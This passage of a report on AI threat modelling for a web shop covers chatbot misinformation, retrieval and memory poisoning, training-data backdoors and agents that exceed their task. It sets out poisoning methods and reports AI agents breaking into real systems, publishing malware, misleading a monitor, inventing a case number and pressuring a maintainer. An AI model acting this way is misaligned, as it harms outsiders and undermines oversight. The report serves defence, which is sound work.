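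System prompts should go into the same version control as the shop's code, which records who changed what and lets staff restore the previous version quickly. The release software should require two people to approve each change. Other code can also add instructions, so reviewing the prompt file alone is not enough. In July 2025 an update elsewhere in xAI's code added discarded instructions to Grok's input and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. This was an accident, not a hijack, but Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. The shop should therefore compare the approved version with the full instructions the model receives in live use, and alert someone when they differ.

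## Misinformation spread by, planted in or aimed at the company

An assistant can give customers false answers even if nobody has hijacked it and its page, tokens and system prompt are intact. Misinformation means false or misleading statements that people may rely on, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Disinformation covers only deliberate falsehoods. The broader term suits a company better because a customer who acts on a false refund promise loses the same money whether or not the falsehood was deliberate, and staff often can't tell at first whether somebody planted it.

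| Case | Example in the web shop | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own system gives a false answer, with no attacker involved | The assistant promises refunds for 90 days when the limit is 30 | The manager responsible for refunds |
| Somebody plants false material that the system reads or remembers | A forged supplier's manual in the retrieval store contains the 90-day promise | The security team, with whoever runs the store |
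| Outsiders spread falsehoods about the company or pose as it | A fake support page lists a fraudster's phone number | Communications and fraud staff |

### Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction within the week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

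Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and the reliance must have caused a loss. The airline owed a duty of care because it was selling tickets to a consumer. It was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It pointed to the page with the correct information, but could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt's reliance was therefore reasonable, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise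 have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", a phrase that press reports often attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

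The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, which leaves open whether a better-prepared company could defend itself that way. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether a warning like Revolut's, which says its AI support answers may be wrong or incomplete, would have helped.

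Air Canada also gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have displayed an answer that a person had written badly, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as one of an AI inventing a policy. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, because the tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page. Barry Sookman's blog (2024) therefore treats the decision as a small step from existing law on automated tools.

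Regulators can reach the same result through consumer law. In Australia, JustAnswer is to pay $10 million in penalties for misleading claims about its prices and affiliations. The ACCC, the country's competition regulator, says some of the price claims came from a chat widget that told people they could join for a fully refundable $2, when they were signing up for a subscription of $45 to $75 a month.

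### How often assistants are wrong

An AI agent can give a false answer because of a person's mistake. In 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* notes that the agent apologised for "unclear messaging" while repeating the wrong figure. The company shut the agent down and sent the customer a correction.

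Mitchell also describes a video creator who, in April 2026, spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to pass a request to a human. The agent said it had done so and gave a case number, but when questioned it said it had made the number up. No approved policy document could have prevented this, because the false answer was about the software's own actions.

These cases show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Companies rarely publish error rates for their support assistants, so the best measurements come from public chatbots. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about elections in ten US states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five containing false or misleading claims for each state, and collected 2,400 answers. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with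 a reference they had compiled from official sources.

In English, 71% of those answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, the overall figure was 55%. The chatbots handled the false claims much better, and none endorsed more than 4% of them in English. They were weaker on routine rules that vary from place to place and change over time, as a company's refund and delivery terms do.

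A second study, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found a similar rate. McQue (2026) reported on it for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and that in 5.9% of answers the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

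Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The nonprofit says it compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. De la Fuente and colleagues also used APIs for five of their six chatbots, and asked each question only once. They chose states partly because the states' rules had recently changed, so their figures probably overstate the national error rate.

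A shop shouldn't assume that either figure applies to its own assistant, which may make far fewer errors because it has to cover one returns policy rather than the election laws of many states. But at 5,000 conversations a month, even a 1% error rate would give 50 customers a false answer each month. Both studies also found large differences between chatbots, which is another reason for the shop to measure the one it uses.

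### Planting text in a retrieval store

An attacker can also cause false answers by planting texts in the retrieval store. The model receives only the few passages closest to the customer's question, perhaps five. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes these passages as drawn from the genuine and planted texts together, so the attack can work only if at least one planted text is retrieved. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which set the pattern for much later work, adds that the text must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. Random characters designed to match many questions fail this second condition, and a persuasive lie on an unrelated subject fails the first.

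*PoisonedRAG* planted five texts for each question it targeted, in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. At that rate, corrupting the answers to 2,000 questions would take 10,000 planted texts. *UniC-RAG* (2025) grouped similar questions and optimised each text to rank highly for a whole group. With only 100 planted texts in a store of millions, it produced the intended output for more than 90% of about 2,000 questions. A large store is therefore little protection, because a planted text only has to outrank the genuine passages on its own subject.

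The experiment began with the attacker's texts already in the document store. In practice, an attacker first needs a way to add them, such as posting a customer review. The planted text can be a false statement about refunds with no instruction in it, so a prompt-injection filter may miss it.

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks* proposes a different filter. Planted texts tend to put the question and the attacker's desired answer close together, while genuine passages usually cover more material, so the filter can remove suspiciously concentrated texts before the model reads them. But good FAQ entries are concentrated too, so a shop would have to check that the filter wasn't discarding its own best pages.

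### What Microsoft counted

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to write advertising into the memories of people's AI assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

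Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons probably explain why so many unrelated companies had them. A security team might therefore start by checking its own company's website, where a marketing plugin may have added such a button without the team knowing.

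Microsoft counted attempts, which succeed only if a user clicks the link, the assistant saves the memory, and the memory changes a later answer. It gives no figures for any of these steps. It acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The study shows that companies want to influence assistants this way, but not that they have changed anyone's purchase.

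Laboratory tests give some idea of the later steps. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories in ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the products' own interfaces, and each saved them in 24 of 25 attempts. In separate tests of the whole sequence, the attack changed the model's behaviour in 41% to 74% of cases when a later question was closely related to the memory, but almost never when the question was about something else. That is only slightly reassuring, since a company that plants a memory naming itself as the best source on accounting software only needs to influence questions on that subject.

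*MemPoison* (2026) reports similar success, with poisoned memories shifting 55% to 67% of answers across ten agents that had no defences. False memories did more damage when they came through a tool or another agent than when they came through the user's own messages. But these were attacks by researchers on particular versions of the software. An earlier attack reportedly planted its poisoned memory more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the attack was tested under largely idealised conditions.

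### Pages written for chatbots to find

An attacker doesn't need access to a store or a memory if the assistant searches the web. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his little-read personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a contest he had made up. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini soon presented him as a champion, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and notes that practically nobody searches for this subject. Germain's page had no competition, so the test is weak evidence for what would happen with questions that thousands of pages already cover, such as which bank is safest.

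*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviews a controlled test by Nestaas and colleagues, who made up a camera and measured how often AI search products recommended it. Adding manipulative text to the camera's page raised the rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages, and the search products have changed since, but the comparison isolates the effect of the text.

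In *GEOHunter*, a more recent study of real advertising, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a network that places promotional articles for paying clients on sites where anyone can publish. Across nine AI search products from the US and China, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. Eight of the products named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading companies in each category. This is much better evidence of influence than Microsoft's count, because it concerns what people would see. Still, the 52% alone doesn't show how often the products would have named those clients without the articles.

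Such an article may contain nothing false, but it misleads by passing as independent advice. An employee who asks an assistant to compare suppliers cannot easily notice this. Tang and colleagues found that checking page content was not enough to catch a coordinated network. They recommend looking at the accounts that publish the articles and the platforms that host them, which is much easier for a search provider than for a customer.

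### Falsehoods about the company, and people posing as it

A company with no AI of its own can still be harmed by what other companies' chatbots tell the public about it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims circulating online, including a fake picture about the airline Ryanair, and some gave wrong answers about the picture. OpenAI objected that the charity had tested through the API rather than ChatGPT itself. All the chatbots that had been wrong about the picture answered correctly after Full Fact published its fact check, which suggests that a clear public correction can change chatbots' answers, although a company's own denial might have less effect than an independent fact check.

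Misinformation can affect a company even when nobody is hostile. Business Companion (2025) reports that Copilot told people they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. This is untrue, and an airline's support staff would have to explain that to customers who believed it.

Wrong contact details are more dangerous, because a fraudster can profit from them. The fraudster publishes a page with the shop's name and a different phone number, and if an assistant repeats that number, a customer may call it and read out a card number to someone they believe is the shop. Stan Ventures' *AI Search Gets Phone Numbers Wrong 36% of the Time* shows how easily this could happen, but the company sells search marketing. Another commercial study, reported in Engage Web's *Research finds AI chatbots providing incorrect info on UK retailers*, found wrong answers in only 10% of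 cases for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. The two studies measured different things, and neither counted customers who reached a fraudster.

Fraudsters also use AI to imitate a company's executives. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) after a video call with faked senior colleagues. The fraudsters did not need to break into Arup's network. Requiring staff to confirm unusual payments by calling a known number would work against a faked video just as it does against a forged email.

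### Does misinformation belong in a security threat model?

One view is that misinformation doesn't belong in a threat model, because security teams deal with adversaries and a typo in a price email doesn't involve one. Security teams don't know the refund policy, can't judge whether an answer breaches consumer law, and are no better than anyone else at answering a rumour. A threat model that lists every way of being wrong may also make it harder to notice the attacks that only security staff can handle. Air Canada and Who Gives A Crap needed somebody to check the wording of customer messages, which doesn't take a security specialist.

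Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covers harmful events whether or not anyone intended them. Honest and planted errors also reach customers through the same document store, model and chat window. If quality staff handle honest errors and security staff handle planted ones, each team may assume that the other controls who can add documents.

Suppose the shop refunds purchases for up to 30 days. An employee might have shortened the period from 90 days on the website but left the old policy in the retrieval store, or somebody might have used a supplier's account to upload a false manual that promises refunds on kettles for 90 days. In either case, when a customer asks about a $40 kettle that broke after 60 days, the assistant promises a refund.

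The customer sees the same words in both versions and has roughly the same claim. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a tribunal would ask whether the shop took reasonable care to be accurate. The fact that someone planted the manual might help the shop's defence if the shop had checked uploads carefully, and a customer who planted it could hardly claim to have relied on it reasonably.

An outdated document written in good faith is no less likely to mislead a model than a deliberately false one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical questions that it could already answer correctly. Adding a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct answers (89%). Correct answers to software questions were harder to overturn across the models tested, so the danger varies by subject.

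In both versions, once the shop discovers the mistake, it replaces the old policy and looks for other copies. If the manual was planted, the shop also has to keep the logs, find out who used the supplier's account, check everything else that account uploaded and expect another attempt. A support team that treats a planted manual as a content error will delete it and leave the account open.

The shop should therefore enter "the assistant makes a false refund promise" once in its threat model and list both causes under it. The refunds manager owns the policy text, and the security team owns the permissions on the store and investigates suspicious changes. The objection is more persuasive for rumours about the company, which communications staff can handle alone. For those, the threat model needs only a line naming who is responsible. Impersonation needs separate entries because it can lead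 to stolen accounts and payments.

### Controls for answers, documents, memories and public assistants

The most useful control on the shop's own answers is to tie them to approved sources. Each policy needs an owner who must review it by a set date, and the old version has to be removed from the assistant's sources on the day the new one takes effect. Otherwise, an assistant that follows its documents will repeat outdated rules. Prices and refund deadlines are safer in a database that the application queries for every answer. Who Gives A Crap's agent could then have compared the customer's figure with the current price. Mitchell recommends a second AI that checks answers before customers see them. It can catch invented policies, but will approve an outdated one if it reads the same document.

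The assistant should decline questions that its sources don't cover and pass them to a person. The application, not the model, should create the support ticket and display its number, so that a customer never receives an invented one. Mild pressure can also lead a model to ignore instructions to refuse. In a test by NPR, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts all except Gemini gave at least some of the imagined voters a list. Saying that the user was in a hurry was often enough. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit such answers and did not reflect normal use. Hurried customers are normal for a shop, however, so it should test whether its assistant still refuses after follow-up questions.

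To deal with planted documents, the shop needs to record who added each text, from where and when, and who approved it. The application can then answer policy questions only from texts that staff wrote, and use reviews only when a customer asks what other buyers thought. Provenance doesn't show that a text is true, but it lets the shop find within minutes everything that came from a compromised account, without rereading every document.

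Microsoft advises people who use AI assistants to review the saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time, though clearing it also removes useful entries. It suggests that security teams search email and chat messages for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" already filled in, but this search will miss links that use other wording. A company could also turn memory off for staff who choose suppliers, since a hidden preference in the assistant's memory would do the most harm to their decisions.

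When a false answer reaches customers, the shop has to correct it for everyone who received it. It needs searchable logs to find the other customers, and a support employee with authority to honour small promises. Air Canada argued for more than a year over a few hundred dollars and became the standard example of a company denying responsibility for what its chatbot said. Paying the $40 for the kettle would cost the shop less than the first hour of a dispute. A lawyer should review a promise worth thousands before anyone repeats or withdraws it.

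Finally, the shop should check what public assistants tell people about it. Once a month, an employee can ask the main ones for its phone number, its refund period and whether it is a genuine business. The employee should use the same apps and websites as customers, because both OpenAI and Anthropic dispute results obtained through an API, and should repeat each question, because the answers vary. If an answer is wrong, the remedy usually depends on the page it cites. The shop can correct its own outdated page the same day, but it must ask the host to take down a fraudster's. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to keep their public pages up to date and open to the programs that gather text for AI systems. This advice suits small companies particularly well, because assistants may find few other pages about them.

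## Poisoned models, leaked training data, stolen computing time and agents that exceed their task

A false refund promise can also come from the model's training, before anyone connected the model to the shop's documents. Poisoned retrieval stores and memories leave the model unchanged, so staff can fix them by deleting the bad entries, but poisoned training data puts the unwanted behaviour in the model's weights.

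### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The hardest form of poisoning to detect is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular name or phrase. Suppose the shop buys 20,000 sample conversations to tune its assistant. In a few hundred of them, the customer uses the same odd phrase and the assistant approves the refund at once. The model learns to connect the phrase with approval, but testers who don't know the phrase get normal answers.

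An attacker may not need many poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned tuning data even with moderation systems in place.

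A company can screen data before training, but harmful data can look harmless, and training a test model on a suspicious batch alone can fail to reveal the harm. Clarke and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, written for other users without the German instruction. That copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

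Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists always combine the task with the name, so training could connect German with either. It favours the task, which has no effect in an ordinary chat without number lists. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. The researchers express this as a formula for the share L of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

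L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the poisoned lists alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The formula is a simplified hypothesis and can't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

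The effect also appeared with worse behaviour than speaking German. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a special system prompt. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time. When the examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest was clean, it did so 15.7% of the time, although under a normal prompt it behaved much as it had before training.

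Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, nearly always tuned with adapters, on data they had constructed themselves. Their results may not apply to the largest models, but many companies tune small models with adapters. If a shop tests a supplier's batch alone, finds nothing and then mixes it with its own tickets in the same format, the mixing could create the backdoor. The shop should test the finished model and compare it with a version trained without the supplier's batch. The researchers also suggest removing templates and tags that reveal each example's source, but they haven't tested this.

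### What a signature on the file proves

Before tuning a downloaded model, the shop should check that it has the right file. A publisher can calculate a short fingerprint from the file and sign that fingerprint with a secret key. The shop recalculates the fingerprint from its copy and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has altered even one weight since the publisher signed, the check fails.

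A valid signature therefore proves where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it doesn't verify how the model was trained. A publisher whose training data included 250 poisoned documents would unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

No test can try every possible trigger, so the company also needs controls that work if testing misses one. It can record the source of each model and dataset and keep the previous version ready to restore. The limits on the refund tool described earlier would also reduce the damage a backdoor could do, because the code would reject an invalid refund whether the model's mistake came from its training or from an attacker's message.

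### The House report on Chinese models

The origin of open-weight models is also a political question in the US. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their seven-month investigation included documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report contains both claims based on evidence and warnings about the future.

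| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day | Evidence | Airbnb's account to investigators |
| Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year | Evidence of popularity | Download counts, which don't show what companies use |
| Replacing one model at DoorDash could take up to six months | Evidence about one system | DoorDash's estimate |
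| Some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics | Evidence of a difference in behaviour | Outside researchers' tests |
| Removing Chinese models later will take years and cost billions | Warning | Comparison with Huawei and ZTE network equipment |
| China will turn cheap models into lasting dependence | Warning | State policy documents, subsidies and new licence terms |

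DoorDash's evidence partly weakens the comparison with Huawei. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company said it could replace most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. The committees also report that stripping the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu would cost an estimated $4,400. Without them, the model refused only 3% to 6% of the requests, down from about 95%. This is good reason to expect more capable attackers, but they can download the model whether or not American companies use it.

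The most useful case for a threat model is that of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model, and a security team that used Cursor could not have found the origin in its own records. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, a list of a product's AI components. A company can already ask its suppliers to name the base model.

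The committees accept that running the models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). But hosting a model there doesn't change what it learned in training. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a test in which code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt said the code was for a US defence contractor.

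Such a pattern could be deliberate or an accident of the training data, and it is hard to measure. The consultancy Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests on five coding models but could score only 1,016 because of refusals. It cautions that its findings describe averages, not what happens in any single use. Companies should therefore review and scan AI-written code for flaws, whichever country the model comes from.

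### Leaked training data

A model tuned on customer records can reveal them even if nobody has poisoned it. The model can memorise text from its training data and reproduce it. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data, which can be harmful even if the text stays secret. For example, if a lender tunes a model on letters to customers in arrears, an attacker who learns that someone's letter was in the training data also learns that the person fell behind on a loan.

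Both are possible because training makes the examples more probable. To test for one customer's letter, an attacker can compare the tuned model with the public model the lender started from. Suppose a 20-token sentence from the letter has a typical probability of 0.3 per token in the public model and 0.5 in the tuned one. The whole sentence is then (0.5/0.3)^20, or about 27,000, times as likely in the tuned model. Tuning makes all arrears letters more likely, so the attacker also tries the sentence with invented names. If the probability rises much more with the real customer's name, the letter was probably in the training data.

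The result is less certain if few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose a test identifies 80% of the people in the training set and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the set, the test flags 800 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about 14% of the people it flags are in the set. An attacker who already had good reason to think a particular person was in the set would be right much more often.

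*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on memorisation. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Because of that selection, the one-third rate doesn't apply to the model's output as a whole.

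A company that rents an untuned model has not put its own customers' records into the weights. Companies that tune on such records usually have few of them and may train on each several times, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. If the model then serves all customers, the company can't set permissions on individual memorised records as it could on documents in a store.

The surest control is to leave customer records out of the training data. An assistant that needs a customer's balance can look it up after the customer logs in. If the company uses records to teach the model tone and procedure, it can replace names and account numbers with invented ones and remove duplicate records, though an unusual story may still identify someone. Hiding the model's output probabilities also makes membership inference harder.

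To check for memorisation, the company can plant invented records in the training data and test whether the finished model assigns them a higher probability than similar records left out of training. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the weights and adding random noise during training. In the stricter versions, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a chosen factor. A smaller factor means better privacy but usually a less accurate model.

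### Stolen computing time

Using someone else's model without permission leaves the owner with the bill, or with machines too busy to serve customers. The owner can end this misuse by revoking the key or closing the server, which would not stop someone who had stolen the model file. However, a thief who has saved enough answers can still use them to train a copy.

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers sent it the entire working prompt of an AI agent that runs on other people's models. The prompt directed the model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a hijacked model would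 pay for this use, and the provider could close the owner's account for abuse.

The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly probes and attempts with stolen keys. This suggests that an exposed server will attract strangers, but it doesn't show how many companies have lost money to an attack, since the decoy only recorded the agent's instructions. In other cases, attackers want the machines more than the model. In July, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described attackers mining cryptocurrency with AI gateways, which pass a company's requests to its models.

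Suppose the web shop pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An ordinary request has 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, so it costs 1.35 cents. At 20,000 requests a month, the shop pays $270, or about $9 a day.

An agent's steps cost more because the software usually resends the task's history with each one. At 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, a step costs 6.75 cents. A run of 100,000 steps costs $6,750, or 25 months of the shop's normal bill, although discounts for repeated text would reduce that cost. At ten seconds a step, the run would take nearly 12 days and cost about $580 a day.

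A spending limit of $30 a day would prevent most of that loss. But once the thief had used up the $30, the shop's own assistant would stop working until the next day. An alert at $15 would give staff a chance to revoke the key first, and a separate key for each application would confine the outage to one application.

A legitimate customer can also run up the bill without stealing a key, by sending long text or asking for long answers. A message with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output would cost the shop 45 cents, or 33 times as much as a normal request. A limit on the number of messages would count both as one message, so the shop should limit tokens as well. If it caps the total input at 5,000 tokens and the answer at 1,000, no request can cost more than three cents, though a customer with a long complaint may have to shorten it. Agents also need a limit on steps, because one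 that keeps retrying a failed tool can run up a similar bill by accident.

A network-level threat model should already include exposed servers and stolen keys. It is more likely to omit a message from a legitimate customer that takes a lot of computing time to process, although web developers have long had to deal with searches that similarly overload a database.

### Agents that exceed their task with no attacker

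An agent exceeds its task when it tries to finish its work by taking actions its deployer didn't authorise. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. All four exercises, built by one outside partner, required the models to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

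Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the name of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

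McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, had attributed a similar incident at OpenAI mainly to poor containment and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, and in July it described the first three as closer to operational failures. It now also attributes the incidents partly to the models' dismissal of evidence that their surroundings were real and their reckless pursuit of the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

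Both explanations are probably right, but isolation alone can't solve the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. In a UK government test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions when the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Many business agents also need the internet to do their jobs.

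The testers had created extreme conditions by asking the models to attack something and switching off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rates may differ in real systems.

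Agents have also caused trouble outside security tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

A threat model that asks only who might attack has no place for any of this. For an agent, the team also has to ask what it might do to finish a task when the permitted route fails. Suppose the web shop gives an agent the job of reordering stock. The conditions behind Anthropic's incidents suggest these questions:

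| Condition in the tests | Question about the stock agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody had listed the permitted targets | Which suppliers may it use, how much may it spend, and does the code enforce both limits? |
| The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access | Has anyone checked what the agent can actually reach? |
| The exercise had no permitted solution | What should it do if no approved supplier has kettles? |
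| A model could not abort its task | How can the agent give up, and how can staff stop it halfway? |
| Outsiders suffered the damage | Which suppliers or customers could a mistake harm, and who would tell them? |

The answers have to lead to limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode would have blocked two of the incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The shop's purchasing code should therefore check the supplier and the amount directly, and refuse any order outside the limits, whatever reason the agent gives.

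## Whether older threat-modelling methods miss these threats, and what newer ones add

The stock agent could order kettles from the wrong supplier without failing a single network, host or identity check. Cases like this support the common claim that older threat models miss AI threats. The argument runs as follows:

1. Network, host and identity controls judge connections, machines and rights.
2. Some AI attacks and failures involve only permitted connections, sound machines and valid rights.
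3. What they harm, such as a model's behaviour or the truth of its answers, is missing from the usual list of assets.
4. A threat model confined to networks, hosts and identities therefore misses them.

The argument is about how much of a system a threat model covers, not the method's age. A team can apply STRIDE, which dates from 1999, to an entire application, so the argument alone doesn't show that STRIDE misses anything.

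### Which threats fit the argument

The argument fits some AI threats much better than others.

| Threat | Does it pass the ordinary checks? | What it harms | Would a network-level threat model miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Only with real or stolen access rights | A confidential file | No, if the team knows it owns the file |
| Model extraction | Yes, for each account taken alone | The value of the model's behaviour | Usually |
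| Prompt injection | Yes, as in EchoLeak | Data, money and the assistant's behaviour | Usually |
| Hijack through pages, tokens or settings | Sometimes | Login sessions, customer records | It should list stolen tokens, but not flaws in a web page |
| Planted documents or memories | Yes, if outsiders can supply text | The truth of answers | Usually |
| False answers with no attacker | Yes | The truth of answers | Yes |
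| Poisoned training data | Yes, even with a valid signature | The model's behaviour | Usually |
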